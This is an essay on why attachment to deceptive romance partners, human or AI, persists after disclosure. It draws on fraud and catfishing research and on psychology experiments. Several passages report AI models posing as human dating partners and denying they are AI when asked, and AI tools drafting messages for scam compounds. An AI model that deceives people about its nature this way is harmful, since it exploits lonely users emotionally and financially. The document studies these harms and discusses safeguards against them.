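# Why attachment to deceptive AI partners persists after disclosure, and what that means for safeguards

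## Deceptive partners and the three things disclosure can change

Some people who form a relationship online later learn that their partner was not who, or what, they had believed. Some break off contact at once. Others stay in love, keep writing or keep sending money, even though they know or strongly suspect the truth. Human fraudsters have long profited from this. AI systems can now play the partner too, and some laws require companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI, so it matters how people respond to that disclosure once they are attached.

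In *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’*, Linderman (2026) followed one such person for the Associated Press. Jean Booth was 43 when a man calling himself Donnie wrote to her on the dating site Match in January 2025. They never met or spoke by phone. By late April Booth had found his photographs on a stranger's Facebook page and had met another woman who thought Donnie was her boyfriend. In May she joined a support group for victims of romance scams. After a meeting she texted Donnie goodnight, as she always did, and told him she loved him. She kept sending money until August, when the total had passed $90,000.

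Booth is only one case, but apparently not an unusual one. Linderman reports that victims often work out the lie long before they cut off contact. Ally Armeson, director of the support organisation FightCybercrime.org, has worked with 880 victims. She compares them to people in a desert prison who can see the bars but find the emptiness outside worse.

Romance fraud is feigning love or friendship online to get money. Romance baiting is romance fraud that leads the victim into a fake investment, typically in cryptocurrency. Catfishing is conducting an online relationship under a false identity, whether for money or only for company or attention. A companion chatbot is an AI product built for a continuing personal relationship with its user. It may be openly presented as an AI.

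The persona is the character the victim or user relates to, as distinct from the person or system producing it. Donnie the widowed paratrooper was a persona. Booth never learned who typed his messages, and afterwards she thought of him sometimes as Donnie and sometimes as "it" or "the scam". One persona can also have several producers. ICIJ (2026), a consortium of investigative journalists, describes dating platforms whose marketing partners find models and employ "chat operators", who build up the models' profiles and translate their love notes in real time. (The platforms deny paying models to pose as genuine dates.)

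Finally, attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to a partner, whether or not that partner exists, and feels distress when separated.

### Three different deceptions

In relationships, the term "AI deception" covers at least three kinds of deception, and telling someone that their partner is an AI corrects only one of them.

When an AI passes as a human, the victim is wrong about the most basic fact of the relationship. Telling them that their partner is an AI would correct this mistake, whatever happened next.

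A human may instead use AI to write the messages. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar, played a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that he had four days to win each victim's love and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software built on American AI models. C4ADS (2026), a research group that worked with the Associated Press on the investigation, examined two sets of tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One combined four translation services based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and covered more than 100 languages. OpenAI has described a related operation in which scammers used its models to generate comments on a target's social media posts, often about golf, and then short messages that probably went into private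 chats. If a victim had asked Koorimannil whether Ella was a bot, he could truthfully have said no, even though Ella did not exist.

The remaining deception can continue even when a companion chatbot is honestly labelled as an AI, because it can still send messages about how much it missed the user or about a day it never had. The user knows what the partner is but may be wrong about whether it feels affection. Attachment can also form without anyone planning it. Scientific American describes people who come to a chatbot for help with writing or a practical problem and stay for companionship. Their conversations come to include pet names and goodnight texts, and they grieve when an update changes the chatbot's personality. Because these users have always known the chatbot is software, they are a useful comparison with Booth.

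### How much of this AI already does

More than 49,000 Americans reported losing a total of $1.3 billion to romance scams in 2025, according to data Linderman obtained from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. That was a rise of at least 14% on the year before. ICIJ, also citing the FTC, gives over 70,000 reports and $1.47 billion for the same year. The two sets of figures evidently come from different subsets of the data, possibly because a report need not involve a loss. Neither set includes people who told no one, or separates AI personas from human ones.

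The best inside account of the industry is *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues. They interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 held higher positions, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and took notes instead of recording the interviews, for safety.

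The insiders described romance baiting as a production line with three stages. In the "Hook", workers send mass messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. In the "Line", which lasts weeks or months, they follow playbooks to build trust through daily conversation. In the "Sinker", senior staff take over and steer the victim to a fake investment platform, where the victim can actually withdraw small early winnings. The person typing therefore changes just as large sums become involved, but the victim is attached to the persona, which stays the same, rather than to any particular scammer.

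Gressel and colleagues report that 87% of staff work on the Hook and the Line. They regard this work as ready for automation because it is almost all scripted text conversation. The figure comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, which the researchers mapped from floor plans and personnel data, and other compounds may divide the work differently. However, the rest of the interviews also suggest that most of the labour goes into talking.

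From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in victims' messages to get draft replies, and had their own drafts translated or rewritten in another voice, such as that of an upper-class professional. The researchers interviewed only people they could safely reach, so the result does not show that every compound used ChatGPT, but it does suggest that human scammers normally used AI by 2025. Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, found little generative AI in romance scams in its 2025 report and has seen more since. The two findings can be reconciled because a reply polished in ChatGPT and pasted into a private chat leaves little for an outside observer to notice.

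The insiders knew of AI running parts of the Hook, and of pilots in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once, but they did not report full automation of the trust-building stage. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models. Gressel and colleagues expected that to change. They also ran a week-long experiment in which participants trusted an undisclosed AI partner more than a human one.

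Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas running on Anthropic's model Claude chatted with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users paid in coins to keep the conversation going. The feed held roughly one real person for every three AI personas. These real people were gig workers who took the live video calls that the AI could not handle, which made the whole app look authentic. When they chatted, another AI model proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. A user could therefore meet both an AI passing as human and a human sending AI-written messages, with no way to tell which was which.

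The studio sold conversation rather than fake investments, and Anthropic's figures count contacts but don't show how many users grew attached. Even so, the trust-building ran on a large scale without a person typing the messages. The finding that nobody had fully automated this stage still holds for the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, up to 2025, but no longer for romance fraud as a whole.

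Cost also looks like a weaker barrier. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) had AI agents attempt romance scams in a synthetic online environment and concluded that mid-sized open-source models could cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), the researchers gave 19 models ten attempts each. The 21 runs in which a model emailed a request for a bank transfer all used open-source models and cost about 20 cents each on average. Because the researchers had programmed the targets to comply, the experiment estimates the scammer's costs but doesn't show whether a real person would have fallen in love or paid.

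### When the truth arrives

Disclosure means telling a person that the partner is not who or what it seemed. An advance label does this before the relationship begins, such as when a companion app states at sign-up that its characters are AI. A reminder repeats the information during the relationship. A reveal comes after the person has formed a bond under a false belief.

Disclosure can also come as a truthful answer when the user asks, but this works only if the user grows suspicious enough to ask and the system answers honestly. Gressel and colleagues tested whether three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, would answer honestly. They instructed each model to play a human persona and not to reveal that it was an AI, then asked it five blunt questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the models ever disclosed that it was an AI. Those models are old,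 but the dating-app studio gave Claude much the same instruction in 2026, and Anthropic found that the model stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges it sampled.

That seems to conflict with the finding in *Cheap Date?* that the safety features of frontier models hold up well against romance scams. The most likely explanation is that the models had different information. In the simulation, the agent's task included asking for money. The studio's instructions read like ordinary roleplay, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. A model that refuses to run a fraud may therefore still write the affectionate messages used in one.

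Evidence about one form of disclosure is a poor guide to another. Someone who reads an advance label never holds the false belief and can decide whether to start, while someone who learns the truth through a reveal has to give up a belief that other parts of their life already depend on. Booth had not looked for a new home because Donnie had invited her to live in his, and when she found the photographs, she was eight days from having nowhere to live. Her reveal also came in pieces rather than as one clear announcement, through a stranger's message, an image search and an afternoon on another victim's couch, and Donnie had an explanation for each.

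### Belief, feeling and conduct

Disclosure can change what a person believes the partner is, how they feel, and what they do. Feelings here include love, longing, anger and grief. Conduct means anything an observer could record, such as sending messages, making payments or blocking a number. Disclosure directly affects only belief, so it can change feelings and conduct only by changing belief, and it may leave both unchanged.

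Booth's belief did change, but never completely. As early as February, she told Donnie that "part of me knew the whole time", and that a sliver of hope had remained. When the other woman, Elizabeth, stopped replying, Booth began to wonder whether Elizabeth was really a victim. Arguably, then, Booth's love did not outlast the truth, because she had not fully accepted it. Some attachment that seems to survive disclosure must persist because the person only half believed what they were told. But doubt does not explain everything Booth did. By Linderman's account, in August she knew somewhere in the back of her mind that Donnie did not exist, and also knew that she would send the money anyway.

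Elizabeth learned the truth on the same afternoon, from much the same evidence. Days later, she had not blocked Donnie either. Then a caller told her that she had missed a court date and faced arrest, and sent her to buy $700 in gift cards. A cashier told her to hang up. This was a second wave, a new fraud against a victim who already knows about the first. Elizabeth changed her phone number, which ended her contact with Donnie, so her conduct changed some time after her belief did.

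An accurate belief about a partner can even make a person more willing to send money. After Donnie, Booth accused another stranger of being a scammer, and he confessed that he was a Nigerian named Clinton posing as an Englishman. She told her friends that he was different because he was honest. In October he asked her for help buying stock for a shoe stall, and she sent $400. It is unclear whether he meant to cheat her, but his confession had plainly become a reason for her to trust him.

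A label that every user reads and understands has corrected their beliefs, but it may not have protected their savings. Blocking a transfer protects the savings but doesn't lessen the longing. Victims who accept the evidence, stop writing and stop paying can still grieve for someone Armeson calls "a ghost they can't even mourn".

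## What fraud and catfishing victims do after learning the truth

Grief of this kind recurs throughout the most detailed study of romance-fraud victims who have learned the truth. Whitty and Buchanan (2015), in *The Online dating romance scam*, interviewed 20 people for three to five hours each and went back to some of them later. Fourteen were women and six were men, aged 38 to 71, and all but one lived in the UK. Their false relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000. The other four had lost only a partner but still felt like victims. They had been unable to find the money before the police warned them or, in one case, before the victim worked out the fraud alone.

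Whitty and Buchanan call the harm a "double hit" because the victim loses both money and a relationship. Most of the interviewees found the loss of the relationship devastating, and many compared it to a death. In most cases it upset them more than losing the money, however much they had sent. Harvey (a pseudonym) hadn't cared much about the money, but he said that the relationship had been therapeutic and had given him a more positive outlook.

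Caring less about the money isn't in itself a sign of love, though. *Emotional toll on fraud victims worse than financial impact, research shows* (Jacques, 2024) describes British research based on interviews and focus groups with more than 90 people, including victims of bank and identity fraud. There too the emotional damage outweighed the financial damage, even for people who had lost tens of thousands of pounds, although bank and identity fraud don't involve falling in love with the fraudster. Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees differ in what they said they missed.

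Paul was angry and upset when he found out, but he also "kind of missed the person that has been created", even though he knew his correspondent had probably been a man. Two interviewees said they would pay for the relationship to continue, although they knew it wasn't real. One was a heterosexual man who had already learned from the police that he had been writing to a male criminal. He may well have been Paul, but the researchers don't identify him. These two interviewees are the study's clearest evidence that attachment can outlast a corrected belief, since neither disputed the facts. However, the offer to continue was hypothetical.

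### Knowing it was a scam and still seeing him

Rose had kept pictures of her supposed partner in her house for a year. After she came to believe the relationship was a scam, she looked for the man in the photographs. She found him, and by coincidence he had the same name as the persona. She sent him romantic emails, but he wasn't interested.

Rose told the interviewer that she had accepted the scam but had not accepted "that he wasn't real". The man in the pictures did exist, but he had not written to her. Rose knew this and had seen photographs of scammers, yet when she reread the emails she pictured the man she loved writing them: "I saw him, even though I knew." Her sister could not understand how anyone could have feelings for something they knew was false. Rose said she kept seeing him until she found the real man, so contact with an actual stranger may have ended the illusion when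 learning of the fraud had not.

Lucy's difficulty was that she expected criminals to be horrible and say horrible things, but the person who wrote to her had been kind. She wondered whether the man in the photographs had started writing to her himself before somebody else took over his account. If so, part of the relationship had been genuine. She kept his pictures on her phone, and at the time of the interview she felt that her current partner could not compare with him.

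Most interviewees found it extremely hard to separate the criminal from the persona, even after hearing that the suspect was of another race or gender. This was also true of people who had lost no money, including one woman who believed that the scammer had real feelings for her.

Whitty and Buchanan call all of this denial, and they report that every participant went through it. But they use the word both for refusing to accept that the scam happened and for being unable to separate the persona from the criminal. Lucy refused to accept the scam, and more evidence might have helped her. Rose already had the evidence and her beliefs were mostly true, but her feelings did not follow them. Since the definition covers both women, it is less surprising that every participant fit it.

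*Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury* gives an example of denial in the stricter sense. Its researchers spoke to 20 clinicians and service providers about clients with brain injuries. The paper reports that clients who found it hard to accept the scam often went back to the same scammer. One man, scammed for many years, still thought the story might be true when the professional who described him stopped working with him. These clients had cognitive impairments, and the accounts come from the people treating them, so the finding may not apply to victims in general. It is also poor evidence about attachment that persists after victims accept the truth, because these clients' beliefs never changed.

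The wording of the interview questions may also have influenced the answers. Whitty and Buchanan's interviewer asked Paul whether he had missed the relationship "in any way", and asked another victim, Vera, whether she found it hard to break off. Both said yes, but a person in their position might have agreed to many sympathetic suggestions. Rose's account is harder to attribute to prompting, because she described her feelings at length and in words the interviewer had not used.

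### Falling in love with the officer

Some victims moved their affection to someone else. The police had found several of the interviewees through intelligence work and had gone to tell them about the fraud. These victims generally described the officers as kind and understanding, and some fell in love with the officer who told them.

Martina was one. She had once been close to suicide, but by the interview she seemed to be coping better than anyone else in the study. Her son had taken her to the bank and sorted out her affairs. Her children had also told her to picture a repellent stranger, whom they described in crudely racist terms, whenever she thought of the man she had loved. She said this was how she got rid of "this person that didn't exist". Even so, she had developed romantic feelings for one of the officers, who did not return them.

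Whitty and Buchanan explain victims' love for the officers as transference, a psychoanalytic term for unconsciously redirecting a feeling from one person to another. They explain Rose's feelings for the man in the photographs the same way. This fits Rose well, because the man had the face she already loved. But victims may have fallen in love with the officers simply because they listened without ridicule, when many victims' families were furious about the money or thought them stupid. Victims who reported the crime themselves, by phone or at a police station, mostly met dismissive officers, and the study does not say whether any of these victims fell in love with an officer.

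Under either explanation, a victim can let go of the persona and still be vulnerable. The officers were honest, but someone else the victim confides in might not be.

### How a confession starts a second wave

Many of the 20 interviewees went through a second wave of the fraud. According to Whitty and Buchanan, it begins when the victim has learned of the fraud and the criminal knows this. The old requests will no longer work, so the criminal needs a new story.

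The researchers describe three such stories. In one, the criminal posed as the police, claimed to have caught the culprit, and offered to return the victim's money for a fee. In another, the criminal posed as a bank manager and told a man that his partner had missed their meeting at the airport because she had died in a car crash, and that someone had to pay for the funeral. That story could work only if the man still half believed in her. In the third, the criminal admitted to the scam but claimed to have fallen in love with the victim while carrying it out.

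Vera's deceiver took this last approach. He appeared on a webcam at half past two one morning, with a small torch, in a room so dark she could barely see him. He said he needed a better camera, then confessed that he was black and not the man he had claimed to be. Vera was furious but hid it, and told him his colour made no difference. She decided the only thing to do was to buy him the webcam, and they spent three nights talking on it.

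By then the Serious Organised Crime Agency, then the British body responsible for such cases, had told Vera this was a scam and asked her to stop talking to him. When the interviewer asked why she hadn't, she first said she wanted her money back. The interviewer told her she would not get it, and she then said she wanted to catch him. When the interviewer asked whether it was hard to break off, she finally said that she had really cared about him, that he said he loved her, and that without him she would be alone again. In later interviews she believed he was in love with her, and she was planning to send him more money.

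Once the agency had spoken to Vera, the man's original face and name were of no further use to him. By confessing that they were false, he could keep up the lie about his affection and present it as the one thing that had been true throughout. He could even offer the webcam as a kind of proof, because it really did show her the man she was talking to, although it could not show her what he felt.

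Vera's first two answers also show why continued contact is an unreliable sign of love. Other interviewees searched the web for the criminals, never found them, and became more distressed. A writer in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, describes how a man's dating account disappeared on the day they had arranged to meet. Even with proof that he was a fake, her pride was hurt and she needed to know why he had done it. A survey that only counted people who stayed in touch would group them all with Vera.

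A confession like the one Vera heard does not always lead to more fraud. Nwaubani's *I went to Nigeria to meet the man who scammed me* tells the story of Maria Grette, a 62-year-old Swedish artist who fell in love with a man who said he was a 58-year-old Danish engineer. He told her that robbers in Nigeria had shot his son in the head, and she sent several thousand euros for the hospital before she realised something was wrong and stopped replying. Three weeks later he rang to confess that he was a 24-year-old Nigerian. He said he had been fighting his feelings for her, and that his fellow scammers had warned him about falling in love with a "client".

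He asked Grette for no more money. She told him she could not live with the relationship unless it matched reality, and in October 2009 she flew to Abuja to meet him. By her account, they turned their romance into a friendship over the next two weeks. She later helped him financially until he finished a degree in the United States. Seven years after the visit, they still wrote to each other often, and he had bought one of her paintings.

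Unlike Vera, Grette cut off contact before he confessed and insisted on meeting him in person. But the phone call would have sounded much the same if he had been starting a second wave of the fraud, and she could not have told the difference at the time. She also kept giving him money, apparently more willingly than before. Most people would hesitate to call that a loss, since she knew whom she was paying and what for. Her story suggests that staying attached after learning the truth is dangerous mainly when the other person is still lying.

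### Booth's payments before and after the photographs

While Vera's story is recorded in a few pages of transcript, the record for Jean Booth is nearly complete. Linderman and colleagues followed her for a year and reviewed her messages, which totaled 10,449 over 237 days, or about 44 a day.

Long before Booth had any proof, she had begun sending Donnie money after raising doubts about him. In February 2025 he told her that his daughter's nanny would abandon the child unless he sent money. Booth told him this was exactly what her friends had warned her about. He berated her for two days and demanded an apology, and she apologised and sent him $7,800. In March she asked whether he mainly wanted her for money, and he asked how she could love a man and not believe him. She apologised again and sent $7,600 for repairs to a house whose address he would not give her.

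Booth had sent $27,000 by the time she found the wedding photographs on 23 April. Donnie replied that someone else had been using his pictures, and that it was suspicious they had only now turned up online. The next day he asked for almost $9,000 to complete his paperwork. Booth demanded a new photograph with a timestamp. He told her she was spiralling, and she sent the money.

Two days later Booth met Elizabeth, and they sent Donnie a selfie in which Booth was raising her middle finger, so he knew she had found out. He answered that he had fallen in love with Booth when he met her and had ended things with Elizabeth. This comes close to a second wave as Whitty and Buchanan define it, except that Donnie kept his persona and explained away the evidence, whereas Vera's deceiver admitted to being a different man and said he loved her.

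Over the following weeks Booth reported him to the local police and joined the support group, without telling him about either. She also sent him $5,000 after he said he had lost his passport in Turkey. Later she sent him her rent money, put her belongings in storage and moved in with her parents. She sent her last $5,000 in August.

If Linderman's figures are right, Booth sent Donnie at least $63,000, or about 70% of everything she sent, after she had found the photographs. The proof didn't protect her savings, but it may not have made her pay more either. Romance fraudsters usually start with small requests and raise them, so Donnie might have asked for just as much if she had never searched for the pictures.

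The truth did not end the relationship either. According to Linderman, Donnie was the one who pulled away, once Booth had nothing left to send. Afterwards, she missed him on some days and imagined confronting him on others.

Booth's bond with Clinton began differently. He admitted almost at once that he was a scammer, so all of her affection for him grew after she knew. They moved from daily messages to video calls, which Donnie had always avoided. When two old friends warned her, she said that Clinton had promised never to ask for money, and that it was sometimes just nice for someone to call her beautiful. That remark suggests that she was not relying on his honesty alone. She had a fairly modest idea of what she was getting from the conversations, and she valued it anyway. When he did ask for money, for the shoe stall, he also said in the message that he planned to meet her soon.

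### What the catfishing surveys measured

The hope of getting their money back gives fraud victims a practical reason to stay in touch. Catfishing often involves no money, so its victims should show more clearly whether affection alone can keep people attached. The catfishing surveys are also far larger than Whitty and Buchanan's study, but most cover who becomes involved rather than what happens after the truth comes out.

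In a 2020 study, Mosley, Lancaster and colleagues surveyed 1,107 adults. They measured attachment anxiety, which often appears as clinginess in a relationship, and avoidance, a discomfort with closeness. People who scored higher on either were more likely to have been targets of catfishing and to have catfished others. Once the researchers took anxiety into account, avoidance no longer made a significant difference. Women were more likely to be targets and men to be perpetrators.

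Mosley and colleagues did not test whether anxious people also find it harder to leave, though they may. According to Discover Magazine, almost 75% of the sample described themselves as victims, so most had been deceived before they answered the questionnaire. Some may have become more anxious about relationships as a result.

Snyder and Golladay (2026), in *More Than Just a "Bad" Online Experience*, also looked for risk factors. They surveyed 1,511 users of social media and dating apps, and 44% said someone had catfished them in the previous five years. The contact was typically short, and the catfish had usually written first. Many of these people probably had no time to become attached, so the 44% is a poor estimate of how many people face the situation that Booth or Rose did.

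*Catfish*, Campbell and Parker's survey of 826 targets and 156 perpetrators, found that catfishing relationships were lower in satisfaction and passionate love than face-to-face relationships. Targets disclosed significantly more about themselves than perpetrators did. *Catfish Relationships*, a student's conference abstract (Valenzuela, 2019), reports that 20% of targets said they had "liked/loved" their partner, compared with 33% of perpetrators.

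These three publications may well describe a single survey, or overlapping parts of one, so their results may not be independent. Valenzuela's sample of 982 is exactly the sum of Campbell and Parker's two groups. Campbell and Parker also co-wrote the study by Mosley and colleagues, and three quarters of that study's sample is about 830 people, which is close to 826.

Targets were surveyed only after they learned that their partner was false, so the fifth who reported ever liking or loving their partner may be an undercount. Some of the other 80% may have been in love at the time and lost the feeling since, or may not have wanted to admit to loving someone who did not exist. The survey can't distinguish these people from those who never cared much. If the figure is accurate, attachment that outlasts the truth can affect only a minority of targets.

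*From Lovers to Liars* (Chitry, 2019), an abstract from the same student journal, addresses feelings after the reveal somewhat more directly. It reports what targets and perpetrators named as the best and worst features of the relationship. Targets most often listed the deception, the lying and never meeting in person as the worst. Among the best were happiness and excitement, the partner's personality, and emotional support such as feeling accepted. Evidently people can resent the lie and still value what they received while it lasted. But this doesn't show that they wanted to continue the relationship, which nobody asked them about.

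Ryan and Taylor (2024), in *An exploration of the motivations of catfish perpetrators*, studied posts about catfishing on the question-and-answer site Quora. They found six feelings in the victims' posts: suspicion, love, depression, anger, embarrassment and stupidity. Of the larger catfishing studies, this comes closest to recording how people feel afterwards. But victims who write about love may be describing the months before they learned the truth, and those who chose to post may have been affected more than most.

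Researchers writing in The Conversation interviewed 27 people from around the world who said they had catfished others. Over a third wanted to confess to their victims, and some had stayed in contact with them even after confessing. Loneliness was a motive for 41%, so many of the catfishers presumably wanted the company to continue. The article includes neither the number who stayed in contact nor the victims' own reasons for doing so.

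### People who leave

Some victims end contact as soon as they learn the truth. A woman named Bridget told the student magazine Ball Bearings that the discovery made her never want to talk to the man again. Victims like her attract less attention than Booth because there is less to tell, but an account of persistence that left them out would be badly misleading.

Even a long relationship can end in one phone call. In *Catfishing*, Birch describes 12 years of conversations with a man called Richard. They met in a chatroom when she was 15, and she believed he was 17. When she was 27, a search service sent her a Facebook profile of a man who had left high school in 1968. The next time Richard rang, she told him what she knew. He denied it, then admitted it, then talked about his drinking and his marriage, and finally told her that she could ruin his life. Birch began to feel that she was the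 one doing wrong. She said goodbye and hung up.

Richard tried to win Birch's sympathy in much the same way that had kept other victims talking. She may have found it easier to resist because the romance had faded long before. They had been engaged for two weeks when she was 18, and in the nine years since, they had sometimes gone months without speaking. She had also suspected for years that he was hiding something. She lost a friend and a large part of her youth, but unlike Booth, she had not planned her future around him.

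Simran Bhogal deceived her cousin Kirat Assi for nearly a decade, using a fake fiancé named Bobby and about 60 other fake profiles. Country & Town House's *Sweet Bobby* reports that Bhogal came to Assi's door in 2018 and confessed. Assi later sued her and won. Griffiths reports in *Sweet Bobby's Kirat Assi reveals if she has forgiven cousin Simran Bhogal* that Assi wants nothing more to do with her cousin. Her feelings about Bhogal don't show whether she missed Bobby, because she could have missed him badly while refusing to speak to her cousin.

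Emma Perrier's story at first seems the opposite of Rose's. For six months she had an online romance with "Ronnie", supposedly an Italian living in England. Refinery29 (2017) reports that she traced his pictures and confronted the man posing as Ronnie, and the relationship fell apart. A year later she wrote to Adem Guzel, the Turkish model and actor whose photographs the man had used. According to The Week's *First she got catfished. Then she fell in love*, she wanted to warn Guzel about the impostor. They began chatting, fell in love and moved in together.

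After an affair with a fictional man, Rose and Perrier each wrote to the real man in his pictures. Rose sent romantic emails, while Perrier waited a year and then sent a warning. But the largest difference may be that Guzel, the man in Perrier's pictures, was interested and the man Rose found was not. If that man had replied warmly, newspapers might have told Rose's story as a happy one too, and Whitty and Buchanan might not have used it as an example of transference.

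Another article in The Conversation analyses a larger set of cases, from the first three seasons of *Catfish*, an American television series whose hosts investigate suspicious online partners. Many of the victims who learned of the lies had no great wish to meet the real person. Others struggled, such as Sunny in the first episode, who found it very hard to accept that Jamison, a model studying to become an anaesthesiologist, was really someone called Chelsea. The producers chose these people because they would make good television, so the mix of reactions on the show may not match the mix outside it.

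Victims often learn the truth from other people, and they don't always welcome it. *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (2026), an interview study of romance-scam victims, reports that friends and relatives frequently saw the signs first. One participant, Tiam, credited her father with uncovering the truth. Melina's sister exposed a scammer by tracing the owner of a SIM card. Shadi's psychologist collected extensive information about her scammer, which Shadi struggled to accept at first. Such help prevented further harm in some cases, but other victims initially resisted it. Victims who resist at first don't necessarily stay, so a study that interviewed people like Shadi in the first week would probably find far more persistence than one that waited a year.

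A victim's attachment can end as well as the contact. Judy, another of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees, thought the police had the wrong person when they arrived. She then felt disbelief and shame, and shut herself away for a time. She said she got out of it by becoming really angry, with herself but more with the scammer. By the time of the interview, she found it hard even to remember what she had thought of him.

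### Why nobody knows how common it is

No study in this literature reports what share of victims stay in love, stay in contact or keep paying after they learn the truth. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (2023) found only 26 empirical studies published between 2000 and 2021, half of them purely qualitative.

*Tainted Love* (2023), a systematic review, cites the figure that comes closest to measuring lasting attachment. In an earlier survey by Buchanan and Whitty, 40% of victims who had lost money were "very distressed over a long period". However, a person can be distressed for years about lost savings without wanting to hear from the scammer again. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, another review, reports intrusive, repetitive thoughts among victims of fraud in general, but a person can also have these without wanting further contact.

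*Tainted Love* also states that most victims end up in a stage of denial that puts them at particular risk of further fraud. That claim appears to come from the 20 interviews, and the researchers who conducted them rightly wrote that it was not appropriate to quantify the responses or generalise from them. For example, two of the 20 (10%) said they would pay to continue a relationship they knew was false. Even if the 20 had been picked at random from all victims, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

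The 20 victims interviewed were not a random sample. Police had identified some of them from intelligence, and the rest had answered an earlier survey about victims and volunteered for an interview. The police route seems likely to find people who were still sending money, and one of the 20 was still being scammed. People who blocked a scammer within an hour and forgot about it had little reason to come forward. Support groups and helplines, such as Armeson's organisation, probably miss them too. *Online Romance Fraud as a Form of Emotional and Economic Partner Violence* (2025) notes that there is little research on who benefits from such groups.

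These samples also miss people who still believe in the partner. They won't volunteer for a study of fraud victims, and won't join a victims' group unless, like Booth, they are unsure. So we can't assume the interviews exaggerate persistence overall. The interviews show that persistence happens and some of the forms it takes, but not how often it happens. Nor can they show whether Vera stayed and Judy recovered because of loneliness, age, the amount of money, how they learned the truth or something else. The catfishing surveys include enough people to compare such factors, but they didn't record who stayed.

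The timing of interviews is another difficulty. Some of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees had only just left the scam, while others had been out of it for as long as five years. Anyone who interviewed Vera only once might have thought she was trying to get her money back. Her belief that the man loved her and her plan to pay him again became clear only in later interviews.

A useful figure would need a sample of people who had formed a real bond before learning the truth, recruited without the help of the police or a charity. Researchers would have to ask them separately whether they still loved the partner, still wrote to them and still sent them money, both soon after the discovery and some months later. Researchers should be able to find enough such people, since an earlier survey by Whitty and Buchanan, using a representative sample, estimated that romance fraudsters had deceived at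 least 230,000 people in Great Britain.

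## Why the feeling can outlast the belief

People often keep an impression after losing the evidence for it, even in laboratory experiments that involve no romance or financial loss. In the classic demonstration, *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), female students tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, a task that was new to all of them. The researchers told some students that they had done well and others that they had done badly, then explained that the scores had been fixed in advance and at random. The students understood and accepted this, but those who had been told they did well still rated their ability more highly, and expected to do better in future, than those who had been told they did badly.

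The first experiment had 60 participants and the second had 144. In the second, observers watched the task and overheard the debriefing, in which researchers explain the deception. The observers also kept their first impressions of the person they had watched, so hurt or flattered pride can't fully explain why impressions persist. Ross and colleagues suggested that people look for reasons behind an outcome. A student who thinks she has done well may remember how easily she understands her friends, and she still has that memory after the researchers withdraw the score.

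Some students got a longer debriefing, which also explained how impressions persist. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) reports that this removed the effects of the false feedback more successfully than just telling students it was random. A police officer who tells a victim that her partner isn't real is giving something like the shorter debriefing. A longer one would also explain that the partner will probably keep seeming real to her for a while, and why.

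### Corrected, and still influential

Ability ratings are beliefs, however, and Paul had few false beliefs left to correct, yet he missed an invented woman. Sherman and Kim (2002), in *Affective Perseverance*, came closer to his situation by measuring liking and belief separately. They taught students who knew no Chinese that 20 characters had pleasant or unpleasant meanings, such as "peace" or "disease". When shown pairs of characters, the students chose the pleasant one 74% of the time. They then learned from the computer that those meanings had been wrong, and were taught neutral ones such as "calendar". After the correction, they still chose the formerly pleasant character 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. By that measure, about two fifths of the original preference remained.

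Forgetting doesn't seem to explain this. When Sherman and Kim counted only the pairs for which a student could recall both new meanings, the figure was 63%. In a later version, students checked the true meanings in a published book on Chinese characters, and the figure was again about 60%. But each experiment had only around 20 students, and a slight preference for one character over another is very different from love.

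In a fourth study, the correction did change the students' feelings, because the new meanings had the opposite emotional charge rather than a neutral one. That may be why it helped Martina to picture someone repellent in place of the man she had loved, though the experiment gives no reason to think the picture had to be racist. News of a fraud is also negative, because it reveals a thief. But if a victim can't connect the thief with the man she loved, the news won't seem to be about him.

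Feelings about how other people have treated us can also survive a debriefing. In Miketta's dissertation, participants played a virtual ball-tossing game in which the supposed other players left some of them out. The excluded participants felt worse, and their mood didn't recover after what was meant to be the most effective kind of debriefing. Even though they knew the rejection was staged, some of the ill effects lasted for several hours after the session, which is still far shorter than years.

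People also keep using discredited information as evidence, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake, a video altered with AI, in which a local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. In the first experiment, 75 people saw a warning beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, and 52 of them agreed afterwards that it was. Of those 52, 28 (54%) still concluded from the video that the official was guilty. In two further experiments, one about a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat, the proportions were 45% and 50%.

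The warning did help. In the second experiment, 32 of the 37 people who saw the deepfake without any warning judged the official guilty because of it, compared with 16 of the 34 who saw the specific warning. Because the official was fictional, some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge, a possibility Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out. A related study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found that further reasons to distrust a witness in a deepfake did not make the warning more effective.

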